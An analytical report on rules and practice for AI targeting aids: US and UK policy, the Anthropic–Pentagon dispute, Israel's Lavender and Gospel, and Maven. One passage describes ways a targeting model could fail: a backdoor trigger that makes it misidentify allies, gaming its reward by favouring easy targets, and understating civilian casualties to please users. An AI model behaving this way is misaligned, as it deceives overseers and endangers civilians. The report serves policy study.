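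## The written rules: the US autonomy directive and Britain's JSP 936

Officers are more likely to practise with a failing aid if a rule requires someone to arrange it. The main US rule on machines and the use of force is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Britain's nearest equivalent is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The US directive applies to weapons while JSP 936 applies to software, so they treat a tool that only recommends targets very differently.

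### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats at the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how the weapon is used.

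Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The heads of the armed services must certify that operators have completed training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Regional and other top commanders may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, its testing and its operators' training.

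Designers must make the controls show which actions the operator performs and which the system will perform. A clear display might have prevented the confusion over a Patriot battery's mode that led it to shoot down an F/A-18 in 2003.

The US directive requires each system to be tested in realistic conditions against an adaptive opponent, and retested when the software changes. The Department of Defense defines "failure" to include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, and enemy decoys. If a crew approves a wrong target because the system suggested it, that therefore counts as a failure, even if the software worked as designed. But the directive does not require testers to measure how often crews follow wrong advice or reject right advice. Its goal is to keep unintended attacks to an acceptable level, since eliminating them would mean never firing.

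Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the displays, doctrine and training allow human judgment. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

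Human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from senior review, but they must still meet the testing and training requirements. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is hard to tell how strictly officials apply it to weapons that are not exempt.

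### Does the directive reach a tool that only recommends?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the directive does not cover decision aids, which is right for most of the software they have in mind but slightly too broad. The directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention or rank selected targets by priority. The directive therefore covers target recommendation when it is a function of a weapon system. But it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and it leaves the definition of that term to the Pentagon's dictionary. On the natural reading, the directive does not cover software that flags a warehouse to an analyst at headquarters, but it does cover the same code in the control station of an armed drone.

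| Duty under the directive | Autonomous weapon | Recommending function in a semi-autonomous weapon | Stand-alone decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing, repeated after changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certified operator training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal review before acquisition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Senior approval before development and fielding | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |

Other Pentagon policies may set some of these requirements for a stand-alone aid, and the checks in the targeting cycle still apply to its recommendations.

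The directive's distinction between the first two kinds of weapon requires little human choice. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The definition does not require the operator to have found the target or examined the evidence for it. An operator who accepts every suggestion within a second still "selects" each target, so even complete automation bias would not make the weapon autonomous under the definition. The only protection against this is the general duty to allow appropriate human judgment, which is vague.

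*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that covers the steps from detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's article argues more cautiously that the directive needs clearer definitions but no overhaul. Its examples include AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders, which do not clearly fit the present categories.

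### The 2026 orders

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have finished one without releasing it, and the memorandum also provided for a classified annex.

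The memorandum is mainly about speed. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", although it also asks for standard testing methods and for AI that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention target recommendations. It makes commanders accountable for AI, but in a clause about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, which does not cover choosing the wrong building to strike. A separate provision may matter more for decision aids because it orders a policy, also within 90 days, for AI in national security systems generally, with reporting requirements. That policy could cover an analyst's software whether or not it is classed as a weapon.

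A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) listed "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" as a possible cause alongside autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which goes further than the 2023 directive. He asked which civilian-harm specialists were working on these systems. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians or allied troops so that the host country would restrict US bases or flights.

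The Pentagon had already changed its approach in January with its "AI-first" strategy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the strategy required suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use" and implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

Targeting doctrine seems to be moving the same way, though the available accounts are second-hand. Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained internal documents showing that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine and expected AI to play a larger part in future. A summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), adds that people initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which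 AI initiates them under human control.

If that is accurate, much depends on what "under human control" means. When a person has to start an attack, ignoring a recommendation means no attack happens, but when software starts it and a person may stop it, inattention leads to a strike, as it could in Patriot's automatic mode. If the software only starts the paperwork and a person must still approve the attack, the change is much smaller.

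### Britain's rule starts from the software

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 explicitly covers decision aids. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images and "decision support toolsets" that develop courses of action. It does not cover search engines or low-risk office tools. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include older rule-based expert systems, but probably not ordinary displays like those on the Vincennes. The American directive, by contrast, covers autonomous weapons even if they contain no AI, but does not cover AI that is not part of a weapon.

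Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its AI projects have proper ethical checks. The UK Defence Journal reported that all of them had done so by late 2025. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board also sends an annual statement of assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants.

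JSP 936 requires someone to set out, for every approved use of a system, where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. The ministry extends this to earlier work, such as making sure that a model's training data is correct. This improves on the inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, which directed their penalties at people in the middle. Naming people beforehand makes it harder to overlook whoever supplied the bad data or chose the settings, although it does not guarantee that anyone will hold them to account.

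The level of approval depends on an ethical risk rating, which combines how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. The organisation itself decides on cases rated "minor" or "moderate". "Major" cases go to a defence-wide oversight body, and "severe" and "critical" ones go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. If unacceptable harm is occurring or imminent, the organisation must halt the system safely until it can manage the risk.

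Assessors base the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. For decision aids, the main safeguard is usually the person who checks the advice, and that person may miss more errors than assessors expect. Suppose an aid makes 100 wrong recommendations and its assessors expect reviewers to catch 90. The rating then reflects 10 errors. If the reviewers behaved like the engineering students in Berlin, 74% of whom acted on a wrong diagnosis, 74 would get through. The rating would be too low, and the person who approved the system might be too junior. Assessors can avoid this only by measuring how often reviewers catch errors.

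### Evidence and advice under JSP 936

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Projects must set performance targets for the conditions in which a force will use the AI, and show that the AI meets them, with more confidence where failure would be more dangerous. Where AI supplements or replaces human decisions, projects must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. A targeting staff would find this demanding, because few forces have reliable figures on how often their analysts err, with or without an aid.

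The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a model reached a particular output, and relies instead on testing to establish the overall risk. Testing is a sensible basis for deciding whether to adopt a system, but it is of limited help to an officer who needs to know whether the aid is wrong about a particular nomination.

A shorter provision deals with that officer's problem more directly. Where AI gives an operator "advice", the project should identify the other sources of information and where they came from, to show how much influence the AI may have on the decision. This would reveal when all of a review board's documents came from the same folder. But the provision is worded as a "should", so a project can treat it as good practice and drop it under pressure.

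Documents and images that people made with AI must carry a label saying so, and the ministry added one to its own foreword. A commander's brief on the warehouse would have to disclose that AI had helped to produce it. The label alone may not change much, since West Point cadets responded almost identically to advice from an AI and from a human analyst. Information about how developers built and tested the AI, which the ministry recommends for high-risk products, would be more useful to a commander who had time to read it.

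JSP 936 requires each organisation to nominate someone to ensure that everyone working with AI is suitably qualified and experienced. The Defence AI Centre coordinates the requirements for specialist roles, and the ministry offers a basic online course. It is harder to judge what happens in practice. The cover note calls the document "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. It tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

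Putting the policy into practice is difficult partly because it costs money. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) note that "Responsible AI is not free", with training and technical assurance among the costs. The Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were among the first to implement the policy at the time. Cockburn and Farrow (2026) were still examining the practical challenges two years later in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*.

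### Following one duty down to the unit

The political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries have endorsed, includes an explicit duty to reduce automation bias through training, but it is not legally binding.

A binding United Nations agreement is not close and might not help much with decision aids. According to Just Security's article, the UN wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but an expert group was still discussing draft text in 2025, partly because states disagree about definitions. The group's subject is lethal autonomous weapons, so unless states widened it, a training duty in its draft would not cover an analyst who uses an aid that makes recommendations.

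The US directive does not use the term "automation bias". It repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which call for steps against "unintended bias", but they mean bias in the AI, not in its user. The directive's closest requirement is to train and certify operators. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, which excludes people who use only a stand-alone decision aid. The directive therefore requires certification for the pilot of an armed drone but not for the analyst whose software proposed the target.

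Another route is the White House memorandum, which ordered a national security curriculum on AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The curriculum is for relevant staff across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, who could include the analyst. The order calls for staff to learn to use AI according to official guidance and keep up with its capabilities and limitations, but it does not mention automation bias or any test of whether they resist wrong advice.

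Public documents show that weapon operators are certified, but not what certification requires. The directive leaves the content to each service and does not set a pass mark, a number of hours or an exercise in which the machine is wrong. Some units may have demanding but unpublished checklists and drills, since armed forces seldom release such material. But a certificate could equally mean only that the holder knows how to operate the controls. It would be far more informative if it recorded how many wrong recommendations the holder accepted in a test, and how many right ones the holder rejected.

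Britain's rules go further on training, because the duty covers everyone who works with AI. The foreword to JSP 936 refers to "misuse or disuse", which roughly correspond to relying on a system too much and too little. But the second part of the publication, the ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for British defence project teams. A handbook for practitioners has been published, and the law firm Burges Salmon describes it as a guide to how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence about it. Its readers are mostly the people who build or buy a system, and an analyst who uses one needs different guidance.

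### When a supplier sets the limits

Contracts can restrict what a military does with AI even where no law or directive does. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought contract changes that would remove the safeguards, and Anthropic refused.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors, suppliers and partners from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Arms Control Association called the measures against a leading American company unprecedented.

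The government's strongest argument is that if a company can withdraw or restrict a tool in the middle of a war, unelected executives may deprive soldiers of something they depend on. The White House makes this argument in its June memorandum, which demands supplies that nobody can cut off in a conflict and criticises earlier dependence on single suppliers. The demand for "any lawful use" also sounds modest, since it leaves the law in place.

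The case for the company's limits is that the law permits a lot. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so controlling a fully autonomous weapon can be a lawful use of a model. That does not mean a particular model is reliable enough to do it, and the supplier may know more about its reliability than the customer does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that commercial models in military decision aids may not have been tested enough for security and reliability. The objection to domestic surveillance is based on civil liberties and would remain even if the model worked perfectly.

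By June the White House had made its position general policy. Under its memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new AI policy, including when they are subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes this to cover companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, because it targets the ability to block, degrade or secretly alter a system, which a written restriction does not in itself give a supplier. Still, the memorandum and the January demand for "any lawful use" together leave suppliers little room to insist on restrictions. Congress may still legislate, and by July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and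 autonomous weapons.

The dispute had less to do with decision aids than the publicity suggested. Claude is reportedly built into the Maven Smart System, but the company's two safeguards, against fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, would have allowed ranking targets for a person to approve. The company drew its line roughly where the directive does, at the point where a person no longer selects the target. Neither side was arguing about how carefully a person has to examine a target before approving it.

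Safety rules are also fragile when they depend on contracts. A restriction binds only one supplier's customers, so a government that dislikes it can buy from another supplier. The memorandum makes switching easier by directing agencies to bring in models from several suppliers.

### Do decision aids need rules of their own?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways think they do, because the newest aids can fail in ways a reviewer would struggle to notice. An enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but misidentifies allied forces when a particular trigger appears. A model rewarded for confirmed targets might learn to favour unimportant ones that are easy to confirm. Another might understate likely civilian casualties because its users prefer low numbers. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, but nobody knows how often they would occur in a fielded targeting system.

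The first recommendation is to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision aids. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack in which AI generated or recommended the target. Operators would carefully review every such target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the aid as a "means or method of warfare".

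The logs and the legal review are the most convincing parts. A force could use the logs to find out how often its staff accept bad advice, provided the logs also include the recommendations staff rejected. Repeated review is more doubtful, because reviewers who work from the same folder share its errors, and people can open every reading out of habit, as some of the Berlin students did. Readable reasoning could sometimes make things worse, since a fluent explanation that misidentifies a school as a barracks might sway an analyst, as a convincing citation swayed physicians. Naming one person also has a drawback if it leads an inquiry to look only at that person.

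The second recommendation is to fund research into reliability and security, including realistic trials on simulated battlefields. The third is a Pentagon-wide purchasing standard that would require suppliers to show that an aid resists manipulation and follows its users' intentions, and might require them to declare what they cannot explain about it. Both would catch some faults before analysts encounter them, which is better than relying on tired analysts to notice them. The last is to train operators, commanders and technical staff in how these systems fail. The experiments with failing aids suggest that hearing about failures is not enough, so a rule would need to require practice with wrong and missing recommendations.

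The opposing view is that existing law already covers the decision to attack. An attack on a school is unlawful or mistaken for the same reasons whether the tip came from software, an informant or a junior analyst. The commander still has to check the target and weigh the harm to civilians, and there is no special directive on how commanders should treat advice from people. The UK Ministry of Defence partly agrees, noting that established roles "do not change simply because the software includes AI". A rule written for a particular technology may also become outdated. States have failed for more than a decade to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and "decision aid", which covers everything from a map to a list of people to kill, would be no easier to define.

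That argument is persuasive about who is responsible but weak on how to prevent mistakes. The law of attack binds the person who approves the strike, and command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates. Neither obliges anyone to measure an aid's error rate beforehand, retest it after an update or find out whether analysts can tell its good advice from its bad. Unlike an informant, an aid can also have a thousand of its recommendations changed overnight by a software update. Britain follows its remark about established roles with new duties for AI, so even a ministry that trusts its existing structure did not think it was sufficient.

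The Pentagon could fill most of the gap by rewriting one exclusion and widening the definition of an operator. Stand-alone aids would then need the same testing, certified training and legal review that it already requires for recommending functions inside a semi-autonomous weapon. Though the edits are small, they would slow the adoption that the White House wants, because suppliers update language models often and each version would need retesting. The Pentagon could limit the delay by starting with aids that nominate or rank targets and leaving those that plan fuel deliveries for later.

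## Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

Since 2021, the Israeli military has used decision aids that recommend targets. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, these aids helped it keep up a very fast bombing campaign in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other physical objects to analysts, while Lavender recommends people. Most of the public detail comes from officers who spoke anonymously, and the military rejects their most serious claims. Writers disagree about whether these officers trusted the software too much or followed orders about how far to trust it.

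### Buildings and named people

Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation that drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The algorithms search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks, and output the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and the system produced 100 a day.

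Three people told the newspaper that Lavender scores how likely each person is to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing address and phone number can each raise the score. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software compares everyone else with a few confirmed militants and scores the resemblance from 1 to 100. Someone then has to choose the threshold score at which a person is singled out.

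A building stays where it is, so the analyst mainly has to establish what people use it for. For a named person, the analyst has to establish whether he belongs to an armed group, which phone is his, where he is now and who is with him. An analyst can be right that someone belongs to an armed group and still cause a strike on the wrong people. In November 2023 the air force bombed a money changer's presumed location seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked it. The money changer had left, and the strike killed two women.

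### The officers' account

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, is the best-known description of Lavender. Six anonymous intelligence officers said that the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes in earlier wars, but that after 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, and Lavender supplied their names, up to 37,000 at its peak.

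About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender 90% accurate. The army then approved use of the whole list. The officers said that from then on they had to treat Lavender's output much like an order and were not required to look at the intelligence behind it. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a man on the list came home, and the air force bombed the house.

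A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. He checked only that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could not catch cases where the software had marked the wrong man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It allowed more than 100 for a senior commander on several occasions.

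### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that analysts must check the basis of each Gospel suggestion against its sources and any other relevant information, and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Being in Lavender cannot by itself make someone a target. A commander, who is never the analyst, then weighs each attack's military advantage against the expected civilian harm and decides whether to strike.

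These statements describe rules, whereas Abraham's sources described practice, so both could be accurate. The IDF gives no figures on how often analysts followed the rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF also does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The disagreement over what Lavender is may be partly about terminology. Sixteen soldiers and officials described it to the New York Times as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. A database that also scores each name would fit both their description and the officers', but would be hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist.

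### What later investigations added

The Washington Post found more variation in vetting than Abraham had, with checks on a Gospel or Lavender recommendation taking anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male. Reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so commanders could not treat the two differently.

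*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) is a New York Times report based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier wars the limit had sometimes been five and had rarely reached ten. The order came about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's list, so the software cannot have been the reason for the new limit.

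Kingsley also found that checks differed between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The newest testimony is in the documentary *NAZA*, which Abraham and Rachel Szor showed in Venice in September 2026. Its title is the army's acronym for collateral damage. The directors interviewed 24 anonymous insiders, according to The Film Verdict. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) summarised the film's message as that targeting decisions routinely allowed for mass civilian deaths. The film adds witnesses, but it is not independent of the original Lavender story because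 Abraham reported both. The two American newspapers did their own reporting, although some of their anonymous sources may have been the same people.

The main figures therefore have very different support:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked at the peak | Four anonymous officers; the military denies that a kill list exists |
| 90% accuracy in a sample | Anonymous officers |
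| 20 seconds per name | One anonymous officer, about his own work |
| Three minutes to five hours per recommendation | Anonymous sources |
| Up to 20 civilians per strike | Anonymous officers, and an order that reporters verified with officers who knew its content |
| 12,000 targets bombed with Gospel's help by 2 November 2023 | The military's own press release |
| 100 Gospel targets a day | A former chief of staff, by name |

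### What a 10% error rate means

On a list of 37,000 names, a 10% error rate means 3,700 people were wrongly listed. A post for West Point's Lieber Institute applies the same rate and concludes that the errors may have affected thousands of civilians. The rate comes from a sample, so the figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people.

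A change of threshold could matter more than sampling error. The officers checked the sample early in the war, but the figure of 37,000 was a peak, and B. said the total depended on "where you set the bar". When commanders defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to mark police and civil defence workers. Suppose that 20,000 people pass a strict threshold and 10% of them, or 2,000, are errors. A lower threshold then adds 17,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, and 30% of those, or 5,100, are errors. The same software now produces a list with 7,100 errors, a rate of 19%.

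It is also unclear what the 90% measured. Abraham describes it in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and working for a ministry does not make someone a lawful target.

Even a list without errors would have prevented only a small share of the civilian deaths that the casualty rule allowed. One officer gave the example of a house containing a militant and ten civilians. If the air force bombed 100 such houses and killed everyone inside, and 10 of the 100 targets were actually civilians, then 1,010 of the 1,100 dead would be civilians. Removing every error from the list would cancel ten strikes and save 110 of those civilians, but the other 900 would still die. A limit of five civilians per strike would rule out all 100 attacks, and B. recalled that when the army lowered the limit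 to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack".

Applying any limit depends on knowing who is in the building, and officers often used another aid to estimate this. It used mobile phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each of 620 sectors of Gaza, and officers usually assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family lived in a house on the edge of Gaza City. If a quarter of the district's people had stayed, the estimate would have been four people in the house. When a strike hit it on 16 November 2023, 52 people were inside because relatives had moved in. The surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel.

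American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about this model from that month on, according to Kingsley.

### Deference or an ordered threshold

In individual deference, an officer accepts a name because the software proposed it, although he is free to reject it and could find evidence against it. Under an ordered threshold, a commander sets the minimum score and the checks officers must make. An officer who then approves a name is obeying the commander, whatever he thinks of the software.

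Michael Hay's article for the Modern War Institute uses Gospel as an example of deference, but gives no evidence about how its users behaved. There is some evidence for Lavender from B., who said that officers did less checking once they saw that the system was right most of the time. People in experiments similarly stop checking an aid that is constantly accurate. B. also said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

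Kahn and colleagues favour the other explanation. In a footnote to their West Point study, they judge that early reports of officers deciding within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected confidence levels that commanders had accepted. They cite only the Washington Post investigation, which does not support the first claim. A five-hour review of one target does not rule out a 20-second review of another, and the newspaper also reported that some checks covered only the target's sex.

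Their second claim is much stronger, and the best evidence for it is in the article they doubt. The officers Abraham interviewed described a formal approval, a required check and a fixed casualty limit, all set by their superiors. In a 2023 lecture, an Israeli intelligence commander said of a similar system, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted for more.

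The pressure for targets began with Israel's political leaders. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. When told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it had not struck 5,000. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, or more than 400 a day.

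A shortage of staff does not fully explain the short checks. The centre that produced targets had about 300 soldiers, according to the Washington Post. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken each soldier about 62 hours. They had other work, and good intelligence can take more than half an hour to collect, but a force willing to strike more slowly could have spent more than 20 seconds on each check.

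Orders do not explain everything either. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "of my own accord" because the pace of attacks had dropped. If the military is right that its rules always required an independent check, officers who skipped it were breaking the rules, which makes individual deference a more likely explanation. The military's defence of its procedures therefore shifts blame from the commanders implicated by the analysts' testimony to the analysts themselves.

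For junior targets in the first weeks, the testimony fits an ordered threshold better than automation bias, though units differed. Automation bias is still possible higher up. A commander who approved a list of thousands based on one sample, then lowered the threshold without testing it again, may have given the software more weight than its accuracy warranted. Practice with a failing aid, like the practice that helped the Berlin students, might have made such a commander more careful, but it would have done little for an analyst whose orders left only one decision, whether a voice was male.

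### Records that could settle the question

The military could test both explanations against its own files.

| Record | Pattern that suggests deference | Pattern that suggests an ordered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | They require an independent check | They tell officers to accept names above a score |
| Review times | They shrink gradually and vary between officers in one unit | They drop across a unit on the day an order changes |
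| Rejections | Rare, even when an officer had opened contrary evidence | Rare, and almost all on the permitted ground, such as a woman's voice |
| Errors found before a strike | A second reviewer finds errors that the first was free to reject | Officers report errors, but the names go forward |
| Threshold settings | Approvals rise while the setting stays the same | Approvals rise when commanders lower the setting |

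A low rejection rate alone would prove little, because it fits both explanations. Comparing officers' conduct before and after known rule changes would be more useful. These changes include the approval of Lavender's list and the high command's tightening of its casualty rules on 5 November 2023 and again by late January. If officers' conduct changed sharply when the rules changed, they were probably following orders. Supervisors could also have added names they knew to be wrong to the queue and counted how many the officers approved.

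A record of errors found after strikes would show whether the real error rate stayed near the 10% that the army had reportedly accepted, but this is the record least likely to exist. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians, even when it reviewed a strike. Owen (2026) reported in September, in *Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended*, that Israel had convicted only two soldiers of harming Palestinians since 7 October. Courts have therefore had few chances to demand the other files.

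## How the Maven Smart System entered US staff work

Much more is publicly known about the Maven Smart System than about Lavender, because the officers who developed Maven have been keen to talk about it. They have mostly discussed its speed, and have said little about how often it is wrong and less about how often its users notice the errors.

### From drone footage to strike planning

In 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, created a team to bring AI into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, in charge. The effort became known as Project Maven. The team first applied computer vision, software that picks out objects such as vehicles in images, to drone footage. The first models learned from thousands of hours of video from Somalia, and US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia began using them in December 2017. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018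 after protests, and Palantir took its place. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on a recent history of the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the system came about, reports that Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to the project, but Cukor found a more eager partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force whose artillery needed targets. The change of direction caused friction, partly because the intelligence community had other plans for the money.

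"Maven" now refers both to the set of detection algorithms managed by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and to the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that shows those detections alongside other data and that staff use to manage a target through to a strike. The published accuracy figures cover only the algorithms, not the platform's advice on which target matters most or which weapon to use.

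### What a user does on screen

In Maven, an analyst looking for ammunition stores starts with a map of friendly forces and known targets. The analyst chooses which algorithms to run on incoming images, and the software highlights places to check. If the analyst nominates one as a target, the system sends the request up the chain of command for approval. It can also rank targets and suggest a unit, munitions and a line of attack for the strike. Afterward, analysts store their damage assessment in the same system.

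Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes working in Maven as clicking, dragging and dropping in one program, which condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems. Merging those systems saves time, but it also removes a chance to notice that two of them hold conflicting information about the same building.

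Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven in late 2024, but accounts differ on how much Claude does. Albergotti's sources say that language models scan and summarise documents and are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Klare writes that the combined system can list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, read damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Both accounts could be right, since Klare does not separate what Claude does from what Palantir's own software does.

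Even when language models only summarize reports, they change what a reviewer has to check. A summary of forty intelligence reports may leave out the one that mentions a clinic, and the reviewer can find the omission only by reading the reports. Language models may have made Maven more useful but also made its mistakes harder to catch.

GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's claim that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The system now takes in more than 179 data feeds. Manson also thinks that the ability to verify and cross-check is quietly eroding as the process speeds up.

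### The 18th Airborne Corps exercises

The corps developed the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and now takes place three times a year, according to the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon). Participants practise the targeting cycle from finding a target to firing at it, starting with simulations and working up to live rounds. In early 2023 a B-52 dropped live bombs on a practice target in an exercise connected to Maven, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

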